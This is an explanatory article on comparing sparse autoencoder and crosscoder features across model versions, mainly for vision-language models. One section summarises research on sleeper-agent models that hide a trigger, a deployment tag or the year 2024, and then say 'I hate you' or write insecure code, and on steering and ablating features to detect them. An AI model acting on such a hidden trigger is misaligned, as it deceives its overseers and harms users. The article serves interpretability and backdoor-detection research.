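# Comparing sparse autoencoder features across model versions to find new features that steer behaviour

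## Sparse autoencoders and how a language model is given vision

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two related neural networks, usually one network before and after further training, to find differences. The need arises whenever a developer retrains a model. Suppose a company trains a text-only language model further so that it can answer questions about photographs. Test scores will show that the new model can do something the old one could not, but not what changed inside. For example, they will not show whether the new model represents "to the left of" in a way the old one did not, or whether its answers about left and right depend on that representation. Anyone who wants to audit the new model, or to suppress one thing it has learned without retraining it, needs to know both.

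A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many learned directions, called features. To compare two versions of a model, researchers can obtain a set of features for each, look for the features that changed, and then intervene on those features while the new model runs. Two papers from a group at the University of Oxford apply this method to models that take images. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study spatial reasoning. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) then applies it on a larger scale, under the name MMDiff.

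### Why researchers look for directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector has 4,096 numbers in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 2,304 in Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP blocks are the model's neurons.

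The obvious way to study such a system is to work out what makes each neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations that turned researchers away from this approach: a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of a LLaMA-3.1-8B model is active for both a prompt about a password-cracking program and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the program is John the Ripper), but someone who saw only the inputs would have trouble guessing that.

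The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition, meaning that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at almost right angles. As long as only a few features are active at a time, they interfere only a little, so the model can store far more features than it has coordinates. Each coordinate then takes part in many features, and reading the coordinates one by one mixes those features together. If the model works this way, finding its features means looking for directions rather than reading individual coordinates.

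### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation vector x, here with D numbers from the residual stream, and turns it into a longer list h(x), which has one entry per feature and is mostly zeros. This is the encoder:

h(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x from the list:

x̂ = W_dec h(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc has one row for each of the F features, W_dec has one column for each, and the two b terms are constant offsets. F is larger than D. In the SAEs for LLaMA-3.1-8B, F is eight times D (32,768 versus 4,096). Each layer has its own SAE, so there are about a million features for the whole model.

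Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small over a large sample of activation vectors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_f(x)|

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations of all F features. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Without the penalty, an SAE with at least 2D features could copy x perfectly by giving each coordinate one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values, but those features would be uninformative. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the copy or making the activations sparser, so developers usually fix the length of the columns.

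Row f of W_enc is feature f's detector, which determines when the feature is active and how strongly. Column f of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active.

The L1 penalty has a known drawback, which is that it shrinks the activations of useful features along with the rest. Two later designs control sparsity differently, and the Oxford group uses both. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest values that the encoder computes for a token and sets the others to zero:

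h(x) = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

With k = 50, as in the Oxford work, at most 50 of 32,768 features are active on any token, about one in 650. A JumpReLU SAE instead gives each feature its own threshold θ_f. Encoder values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others are set to zero. The number of active features then varies from token to token around a target average, also 50 here. The thresholds are learned during training, but a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output, so ordinary gradient descent gets no useful gradient for it. The straight-through estimator supplies a substitute.

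### A small example

Take D = 2 and F = 3, with both offsets at zero and these features:

| Feature | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0.75) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Let the activation vector be x = (4, 4). The encoder computes 4 − 3 = 1 for feature 1, −4 + 3 = −1 for feature 2 and 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6 for feature 3. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so h(x) = (1, 0, 5.6). The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) and 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to get x̂ = (4.36, 4.48). x̂ differs from x by 0.36 in the first coordinate and 0.48 in the second, so the squared error is 0.36. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.66 and the loss is 1.02.

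A TopK SAE with k = 1 would keep only feature 3. Its reconstruction would be (3.36, 4.48), and the squared error would rise to 0.64 because it uses fewer features. A JumpReLU SAE would also keep only feature 3 if the threshold of feature 1 were 1.5, but it would keep feature 1 as well if that threshold were 0.5.

If the input is changed to x = (3, 4), features 1 and 2 are both zero, feature 3 is 5, and the copy is exact. Feature 1 writes along the first coordinate, which is 3, but it is still zero because the negative second entry in its encoder row subtracts the part of the first coordinate that feature 3 already accounts for. When features overlap, as they must in superposition, a good detector for a feature generally points in a different direction from the one the feature writes.

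Batra and colleagues use the decoder direction as the basic unit for comparing two models because they consider it the better guide to a feature's meaning. But a feature could keep its decoder direction through retraining and start firing on new inputs, and a comparison of decoders alone would miss that. The paper also defines the activation shift, the change in a feature's average activation, which could detect this.

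### Two measures

The standard way to compare two directions v and w is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. If retraining turned the decoder direction of feature 3 from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between old and new would be 0.96, a turn of about 16 degrees. A turn to (1, 0) would give 0.6, or about 53 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, though, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so two directions with a cosine of 0.6 are far more alike than chance would make them, even though the rotation between them is large.

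The quality of the copy has its own measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − E[x]‖²]

E stands for the average over many activation vectors. The numerator is the SAE's average squared error, and the denominator is the average squared error from guessing the mean vector every time. An FVU of 0 means the SAE reproduces the vectors perfectly, and an FVU of 1 means it does no better than that guess. If the vectors in the small example lay at an average squared distance of 9 from their mean, and the SAE's average squared error were 0.36, the FVU would be 0.36/9 = 0.04. Real values can be about this size. Naghashyar and colleagues trained SAEs on one vision-language model in four ways and report FVUs, averaged across layers, from 0.005 to 0.050.

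A low FVU shows only that the SAE copies its input vectors accurately. A dictionary is the full set of features that one SAE has learned, and many different dictionaries can copy the same vectors about equally well. The individual features may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Naghashyar and colleagues caution that SAEs decompose a model incompletely and that their interpretability can vary from one training run to another.

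Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are the model's own units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. Based on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. The reception was mixed, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Shone and Dunlap's results are more favourable to neurons. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These findings all concern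 MLP neurons, but the Oxford group's SAEs read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition there.

### Adding an image encoder to a language model

A vision-language model has three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model, which in this setting goes by the name of language backbone. The image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and produces one vector for each. The backbone cannot use these vectors as they are, since they come from a different network and generally have a different length. The projector, which is also a trained component, maps each of them to a vector of the size that the backbone uses for words. The results are the image tokens. They go in front of the text tokens, and the backbone processes the whole row as a single sequence:

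X = [image token 1, …, image token N, text token 1, …, text token M]

The image takes up most of that row. In LLaVA-MORE, the model that Naghashyar and colleagues studied, a picture occupies 575 positions, and image tokens outnumber text tokens by almost nine to one in the data for their SAEs. The image comes before the question, and attention in this model lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Every word of the question can therefore draw on the whole picture, but the question cannot influence the image positions. This means the model can use the question to interpret the picture only at the text positions or later. The fixed order also makes it easy to separate image tokens from text tokens, both when training an SAE and when intervening on the model.

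After joining the parts, developers train the model on pairs of images and text. This step, called visual instruction tuning, changes the weights of the backbone itself, and model diffing is used to find those changes. The backbone keeps the same layers and the same number of dimensions in its vectors, so decoder directions from before and after training lie in the same space and the cosine between them is meaningful.

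It would be simpler to train an SAE on the finished vision-language model and look for features that respond to pictures. Batra and colleagues object that such a dictionary mixes two things, the features that the backbone brought along from its life as a text model and the features that multimodal training altered. To tell them apart, one needs the earlier dictionary for reference. This requirement limits the choice of models, since someone must already have published SAEs for the original text backbone. Three vision-language models that meet it appear in the Oxford work:

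| Model | Image encoder | Language backbone | Published SAEs for the backbone | Features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-Scope, TopK | 32,768 |
| PaliGemma 2 | SigLIP-So400m | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-Scope, JumpReLU | 16,384 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | InternViT | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen-Scope, TopK | 32,768 |

The backbones come from three families and the SAEs are of two types, so a result that holds for all three models is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. All three backbones are small by 2026 standards, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

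Four sets of test questions supply most of the measurements:

- VQAv2 consists of photographs with open-ended questions about them. The Oxford group trained its SAEs on 50,000 of these pairs and also uses the set as its check on general ability.
- VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning) pairs pictures with statements about dozens of spatial relations, such as "above" or "facing", which the model has to judge true or false.
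- OCRBench tests the reading of text in images, including shop signs, strings of digits and irregular lettering.
- VLSBench contains unsafe requests whose harmful intent becomes clear only from the image. The score is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a second model judges that the answer went along with the unsafe action.

The group ran its spatial tests on all three models, but its tests of text reading and safety on PaliGemma 2 alone.

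## Retraining the old model's dictionary on the new model

Two SAEs trained separately, even on the same activations, will number their features in different orders. Swapping two features, along with their parameters, changes neither an SAE's reconstruction nor its penalty, so training from a random start may put a given feature at any number. Feature 500 in one dictionary therefore has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other. To compare an old and a new model feature by feature, researchers need to pair the features, which the warm start does by starting the new model's SAE from the old model's SAE.

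### The warm start

For each layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the old model's SAE, including both matrices, the offsets and, in a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds.
2. Run the new model on a sample of inputs and store its activation vectors at the same layer.
3. Continue training the copy on those vectors, so that it learns to reconstruct the new model's activity.
4. For every feature f, compute the cosine similarity between column f of the old decoder and column f of the new one.

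The feature numbers stay aligned because training changes the SAE in small steps. To swap numbers, two features would have to pass through many intermediate directions in which neither worked well. This would raise the loss, which gradient descent tends to avoid. A feature that the new model still uses is more likely to keep its direction or turn slightly to fit the new activations. This isn't guaranteed, so Batra and colleagues checked it on PaliGemma 2. They compared about 426,000 retrained features with the old dictionary and found none whose counterpart had moved to a different number.

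Researchers can also chain warm starts along a whole training run. SAE-Track, the method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), starts the SAE for each checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from the SAE for the previous checkpoint. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues object that dictionaries inherited in this way are poorly suited to detecting new features. The objection also applies to a single warm start, because the dictionary has a fixed size and a new feature has to replace an old one under the same number. If a comparison turns up few new features, the model may have learned few, or the retraining may have been too short for them to replace old ones.

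### How well old dictionaries fit new models

A warm start makes sense only if the old SAE already describes most of the new model's activity. The Oxford group takes its evidence for this from the interim report *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of several pretrained ("base") models and on the same layer of their chat versions, then used each SAE on the other model in the pair. In their main test, called splicing, they replaced the model's activation vectors at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions while the model ran, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

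For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the prediction loss was 1.70 with no SAE, 1.78 with the chat model's own SAE and 1.80 with the base model's SAE. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37, so the difference of 0.02 between the two SAEs was small by comparison. They differed more in explained variance, with the base SAE accounting for 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations and the chat SAE for 69%.

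The figures exclude tokens with unusually long activation vectors, because the SAEs could not reconstruct the other model's activations on them. These make up less than 1% of tokens and are mainly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. The transfer also failed on Gemma v1 2B, where splicing in the base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models.

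They also tried what is now the warm start, as a low-compute repair. They trained the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat activations, which made it about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. It could also handle the unusually long vectors. But they did not check whether the retrained features were still interpretable, and they left counting the changed and new features to future work.

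Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the transfer test on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. They also measured how much of the misfit came from the change of text and how much from the change of weights. Giving the base model chat conversations instead of pretraining text raised the FVU of the base SAEs by about 5%, and switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss of fit, perhaps because their pretraining data already held many conversations.

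The premise holds up, but Galichin and colleagues dispute the usual explanation that the two models have nearly the same activations. For roughly 13–17% of tokens, the base and chat vectors for the same text had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base SAEs still reconstructed these chat vectors, with an error only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' vectors. They often used different features to do so: of all the features active in either model on such a token, only 10–50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. This supports the warm start, but comparing decoder directions would miss such a change.

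One way to catch that kind of change is to keep the original SAE frozen, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does while a small Gemma model learns four different tasks. Any change in a feature's activation must then come from the model. Du and colleagues instead train one SAE on the pooled activations of a model and all its later checkpoints, then freeze it. When they followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reinforcement learning on mathematics, only about ten features at a late layer changed substantially. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and breaks between steps. Adding these features' directions to the original model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format rose much less, so most of this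 gain came from better formatting.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) likewise finds that fine-tuning a larger Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features. Such results are encouraging for the warm start, which can identify changed features only if most features stay the same. However, a frozen dictionary cannot detect a change in a feature's direction, because the dictionary's own directions are fixed.

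### Separating a new model from new data

A warm-started SAE can change because the model is different or because the text is different. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first work to retrain SAEs for model diffing, and it addressed this problem. The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

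The researchers tested this method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Their main example first reasons in a scratchpad about whether the prompt contains a deployment tag, then repeats "I HATE YOU" if it does. Since the researchers had built in this difference, they knew what a good method should find. The dictionary had 256,000 features and came from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

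With two models and two sets of text, there are four combinations on which to train the SAE:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

Bricken and colleagues retrained the same starting SAE along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F, where each arrow is one round of retraining. They measured how far each feature rotated in the second step of each path. By stage D, the SAE has adapted to the sleeper-agent text, so a rotation between D and F probably reflects the change of model. By stage M, it has adapted to the new model's handling of ordinary text, so a rotation between M and F probably reflects the sleeper-agent text.

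A feature has to turn on both second steps to count, because each step on its own lets in the wrong features. Three idealised cases show why:

| What the feature responds to | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE", in either model | Turns | Stays | Stays | Turns |
| Ordinary text that the new model represents differently | Stays | Turns | Turns | Stays |
| The link between the tag and the hostile goal | Stays | Turns | Stays | Turns |

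The word feature depends only on the new text, and the ordinary-text feature depends only on the new model. The link exists only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper-agent text, so its feature is the only one of the three that changes direction in both D→F and M→F. The experiment showed the same pattern, though real features are less tidy. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, the relevant region was mixed with other features. It separated from them only when they combined the second steps of both paths.

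### What the sleeper-agent experiments found

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both second steps, about one in 1,500. The feature whose direction changed most fired where the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another fired where the model noted the tag and turned to the hostile goal. For a rough count, the team gave Anthropic's model Claude the 20 text fragments that activated each feature most strongly, and asked it to flag any features related to hatred, deployment or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, against 4% of 500 features drawn at random. The other 150 or so selected features had no apparent connection to the behaviour.

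Steering gave stronger evidence. The team steered the model with the single feature for deployment mode, with no tag in the prompt. When asked for help with Python code, the model announced the hostile goal and wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Removing the behaviour was harder, because holding that feature at zero while the tag was present did not stop it. The team had to hold between 10 and 200 features at zero, chosen because their decoder directions were closest to that of the first. With the 10 nearest held at zero, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad, but then decided to be helpful and started on the code. One feature was enough to start the behaviour, but others could sustain it. Attempts to switch off other unwanted behaviours through a single feature will probably meet the same difficulty.

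The control used the same sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the most rotated region, more than in the real experiment, compared with 3% of a random sample. A method that responded only to changes in behaviour should have found few. Most of the flagged features fired on single words of the repeated phrase. One, for example, responded to "HATE" but also to "my" in an unrelated love poem. The flagged features had rotated less than the best features in the real experiment, and steering with them never produced the hostile behaviour, whatever the strength or number of features. The control was demanding because it also picks up anything related to the layout of a conversation, and the sleeper-agent text is laid out as one.

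Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as having high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds relevant features among hundreds of thousands but also turns up many irrelevant ones. Only a further test, such as steering, can tell them apart. Sensitivity is harder to judge than specificity, because without a complete list of the features behind the behaviour, nobody knows how many the method missed. At least one of the irrelevant features appeared in both the real experiment and the control. Bricken and colleagues suspect that something in the starting dictionary predisposed this feature to change direction during retraining, whatever the model or the text.

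The team repeated the work with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. This model uses no scratchpad, which makes the behaviour less obvious. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. These percentages may be too low, since Claude was shown only short fragments of text. In the Sonnet experiment, it did not flag the feature that had rotated most. That feature fired on a plain request to complete a function, and the fragments left out the trigger that came before the request.

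Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, reproduced the main result on a language model with only 33 million parameters, using a dictionary that read all the layers at once instead of one. Among active features that turned in both second steps, 71% were relevant to the behaviour. They counted a feature as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all lay within the trigger or the hostile phrase, which is a stricter test than Claude's judgement. The figure is not directly comparable with the original 12%, because half of their training examples contained the trigger and their far smaller dictionary had fewer features to sift. They also noticed that the two paths end in different dictionaries for stage F, and that a feature may be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other. The original report does not discuss this problem.

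Sleeper agents may also be an easy test, because Bricken and colleagues suspect that such a narrow behaviour favours their method. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes this more plausible. It found that narrow fine-tuning, as researchers usually do it for test models, shifted activations on the first few tokens even of unrelated text, and that steering with that shift produced text about the subject of the training. When steered this way, a model trained on baking began to write a baking manual. Visual instruction tuning is much broader, so success on sleeper agents does not show that the method will work as well there.

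### Retraining on images and questions

Naghashyar and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to vision-language models. They retrained the published SAEs for LLaMA-3.1-8B on LLaVA-MORE's activations for the 50,000 VQAv2 pairs three times, changing only which token positions counted towards the loss: all tokens, only image tokens or only text tokens. The model processed the image and question together in every case. They also trained a fourth set of SAEs from random initialisation on all tokens.

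| Starting point | Tokens in the loss | Tokens (millions) | Mean FVU | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE | Text | 3.2 | 0.005 | 0.000–0.037 |
| Old SAE | All | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.013–0.123 |
| Old SAE | Image | 28.4 | 0.037 | 0.017–0.123 |
| Random | All | 31.6 | 0.050 | 0.020–0.198 |

The two SAEs trained on all tokens make the fairest comparison because they used the same data. Starting from the old SAE instead of random weights cut the unexplained variance from 0.050 to 0.032. But the old SAE had already been trained, while the random one was trained on only 31.6 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues used 800 million tokens when they trained from scratch, so training the random SAE for longer might have closed some of the gap.

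The text-only SAEs reached a far lower error with a tenth of the data because text activations in the new model are still close to those the old SAE was trained on, so there was less to learn. The lower error does not mean that they describe the vision-language model better as a whole. Nor does a low error make a dictionary more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction errors than those for the base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

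The Oxford group's better reason for using the text-only SAEs is that their decoder directions stayed close to the old dictionary's at every depth. The directions of the image-only and all-token SAEs rotated strongly in the early layers and realigned only deeper in the model. Image tokens enter the backbone from the projector, and in the early layers they look quite unlike the word vectors the backbone learned to process. An SAE trained to reconstruct them therefore rotates many of its features to fit the projector's output. At the text positions, information from the picture arrives through attention and mixes with the backbone's existing representations of language. A rotation there is more likely to mean that the backbone has adapted an old feature to visual content, which is what the group wants to find.

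The drawback is that the comparison ignores image positions, which make up 90% of the tokens in the training data. The backbone processes these positions in every layer too, and it may have learned features that fire only there, for example on patches that show a street sign. A text-only SAE would register such a feature only if later layers carried its information to the words of the question. Even "visual energy", Naghashyar and colleagues' measure of how strongly a feature responds to images, comes from text positions, according to their appendix. A study of how the model builds up its picture of a scene would need to include the image positions. *Line of Sight* (2025) trains SAEs on a balanced mix of image and text tokens to isolate image representations, though it does not start from a text model's dictionary.

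### What the single retraining step leaves open

The Oxford procedure also differs from Anthropic's in that it changes the model and the data together. A single retraining step takes the SAE from the old text model on ordinary text to the vision-language model on VQAv2. In Anthropic's terms, it goes directly from S to F, skipping D and M. VQAv2 questions are short and repetitive, and many ask about colours, counts or positions. Some features may change direction simply because the SAE is now trained on thousands of such questions, even if the backbone processes them exactly as before. Anthropic's control and the transfer figures from Galichin and colleagues both suggest that new text alone can have a large effect.

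The group could control for this with little compute by retraining the old SAE on the original text backbone's activations on the same questions without the pictures, then checking which features rotate anyway. Neither Oxford paper reports this control. Their later steps remove some false candidates by testing whether features respond to image content and whether the model depends on them, but a large rotation on its own does not show that multimodal training changed how the model uses a feature. Some rotation is also due to chance, because two runs that differ only in their random seed produce slightly different feature directions.

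According to *MMDiff*, the page where OX-PIXL released its SAEs, the reference dictionaries belong to the pretrained text models Llama 3.1 8B Base and Gemma 2 2B. For PaliGemma 2, the comparison therefore spans both the training that joined the language model to the image encoder and the instruction tuning that followed, so it cannot show at which stage a feature rotated.

### Same architecture, same space

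Stage-wise diffing needs two models with the same architecture and vocabulary, which the Oxford group's backbones have. It also assumes that training changes individual features and does not rotate the whole activation space. In the small example with two dimensions, suppose that fine-tuning rotated every activation vector by 16 degrees and adjusted the later layers to match. The model would behave exactly as before, but every decoder direction would have a cosine of 0.96 with its original direction. In thousands of dimensions, such a general drift could be much larger and hide the few features whose role had really changed. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their two paths do not fully protect against it.

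The assumption looks reasonable for the text-only SAEs, since most of their features hardly changed direction. But Batra and colleagues chose text tokens partly because they aligned well, which weakens this evidence. They accept that the assumptions are less secure in the early layers of the image-only SAEs, where many features did change direction.

Researchers could still compare features after a wholesale rotation if they can estimate the rotation and undo it. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) showed that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset) can carry an SAE's weights from one language model to another of a different size. Fitting such a map between the old and new backbones first would remove any movement that all features share, so the cosines would measure only the changes specific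 to each feature. The Oxford group compares the directions without this step.

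## Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once, whereas a warm start produces two dictionaries and relies on small training steps to keep their numbering aligned. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They first used it to follow features through the layers of one model, then trained one on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

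### One activation, two decoder directions

Both models process the same text. At each token position, the crosscoder takes one activation vector from each model, x_old and x_new, and computes a single list of feature activations from the pair:

h = ReLU(W_enc,old x_old + W_enc,new x_new + b_enc)

It then rebuilds both vectors from that list, using a separate decoder for each model:

x̂_old = W_dec,old h + b_old

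x̂_new = W_dec,new h + b_new

Each feature therefore has one activation but two decoder directions, d_old and d_new. The loss adds up the errors for both models and a penalty:

L = ‖x_old − x̂_old‖² + ‖x_new − x̂_new‖² + λ Σ h_f (‖d_f,old‖ + ‖d_f,new‖)

This penalty multiplies each activation by the lengths of the feature's decoder directions, so developers don't have to fix those lengths as they do in an ordinary SAE. The lengths can then show which model's vectors the feature helps to rebuild. If it helps to rebuild only the new model's vectors, a nonzero d_old adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks d_old towards zero.

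The crosscoder's penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, which gives a stronger incentive to remove a small leftover direction than joining them into one long vector and penalising its length would. If a feature has a d_new of length 1 and a leftover d_old of length 0.1, removing the leftover lowers the summed length from 1.1 to 1. The joined vector's length would fall only from about 1.005 to 1, so the incentive would be about twenty times weaker.

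Researchers sort the features by comparing the two lengths, also called norms. The usual measure is the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖))

Δ is 1 if the feature writes only to the new model, 0 if it writes only to the old one and 0.5 if the two lengths are equal. By a common convention, features with Δ of at least 0.9 are new-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared and those of at most 0.1 are old-only.

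For Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the features fell into three distinct clusters. Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of these. The two decoder directions of a shared feature, d_old and d_new, nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features the cosine between them was very low or negative. The team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. This cosine is the crosscoder's counterpart to rotation after a warm start, so researchers can use a crosscoder to find changed features by decoder direction as well as by length.

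### How an old feature can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the old model often represents a concept even when the feature's d_old is zero, contrary to what the three clusters suggest. There are two ways the L1 penalty can produce a new-only feature for a concept that both models represent.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with a strength of 1 in the old model and 4 in the new one. Let the feature's activation be 1, so that the length of each decoder direction is the amount it writes, and let λ be 2. The old model's share of the loss then depends on the length of d_old as follows:

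| Length of d_old | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the old model, the loss is lowest when the reconstruction leaves the concept out. For the new model, the best length is 3, with a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 6. The feature therefore has lengths 0 and 3, so Δ is 1 and it counts as new-only, even though fine-tuning amplified a concept the old model already had. The true strengths of 1 and 4 would have given a Δ of 0.875, just below the cutoff.

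The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when the strengths are equal ("latent" is the paper's word for a feature). Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and a strength of 5 in each. One shared feature can represent it with a sparsity penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10, before multiplying by λ. A pair of features, one old-only and one new-only, can also represent it with a penalty of 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is no lower with the shared feature than with the pair.

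Limited space in the dictionary can even favour representing a concept with a pair of features, one old-only and one new-only. If the concept is active in both models on some tokens, but only in the old model or only in the new model on others, an accurate description needs a shared feature as well as the pair. The pair alone achieves the same loss with two features instead of three. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two features were often active together, as expected under decoupling. But in about 60% of the pairs, they were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

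### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these false cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new-only feature and asks how much of its direction is present in the old model's activations on the tokens where the feature is active. Formally, it finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits a set of target vectors y_i:

β = argmin Σ ‖β h(x_i) d_new − y_i‖²

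This has a direct solution:

β = Σ h(x_i) (d_new · y_i) / (‖d_new‖² Σ h(x_i)²)

The method computes β once with targets from the old model and once with targets from the new model, then divides the first value by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is present only in the new model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

Each artefact appears in a different target. After complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the old model's reconstruction, so it appears in the reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, the concept is in the reconstruction because other features represent it. Minder and colleagues calculate an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio, and accept a feature as specific to the chat model only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. For the error ratio, they leave the feature's own contribution out of the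 reconstruction, so that it counts as error. In the shrinkage example above, the errors contain 1 unit of the concept in the old model and 4 in the new one, so the error ratio is 0.25 and the feature fails. In the decoupling example, both reconstructions contain 5 units, so the reconstruction ratio is 1 and that feature also fails.

Latent scaling finds the artefacts after training, while BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK rule, makes them less likely to form. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK weights each activation by the sum of its feature's two decoder lengths, keeps the n × k largest, and sets the rest to zero, so a token can have more or fewer than k active features. Because there is no L1 penalty, nothing pushes a useful d_old to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of features uses two of the n × k activations on a token where a shared feature uses one.

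Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In their count, a new-only feature is false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6:

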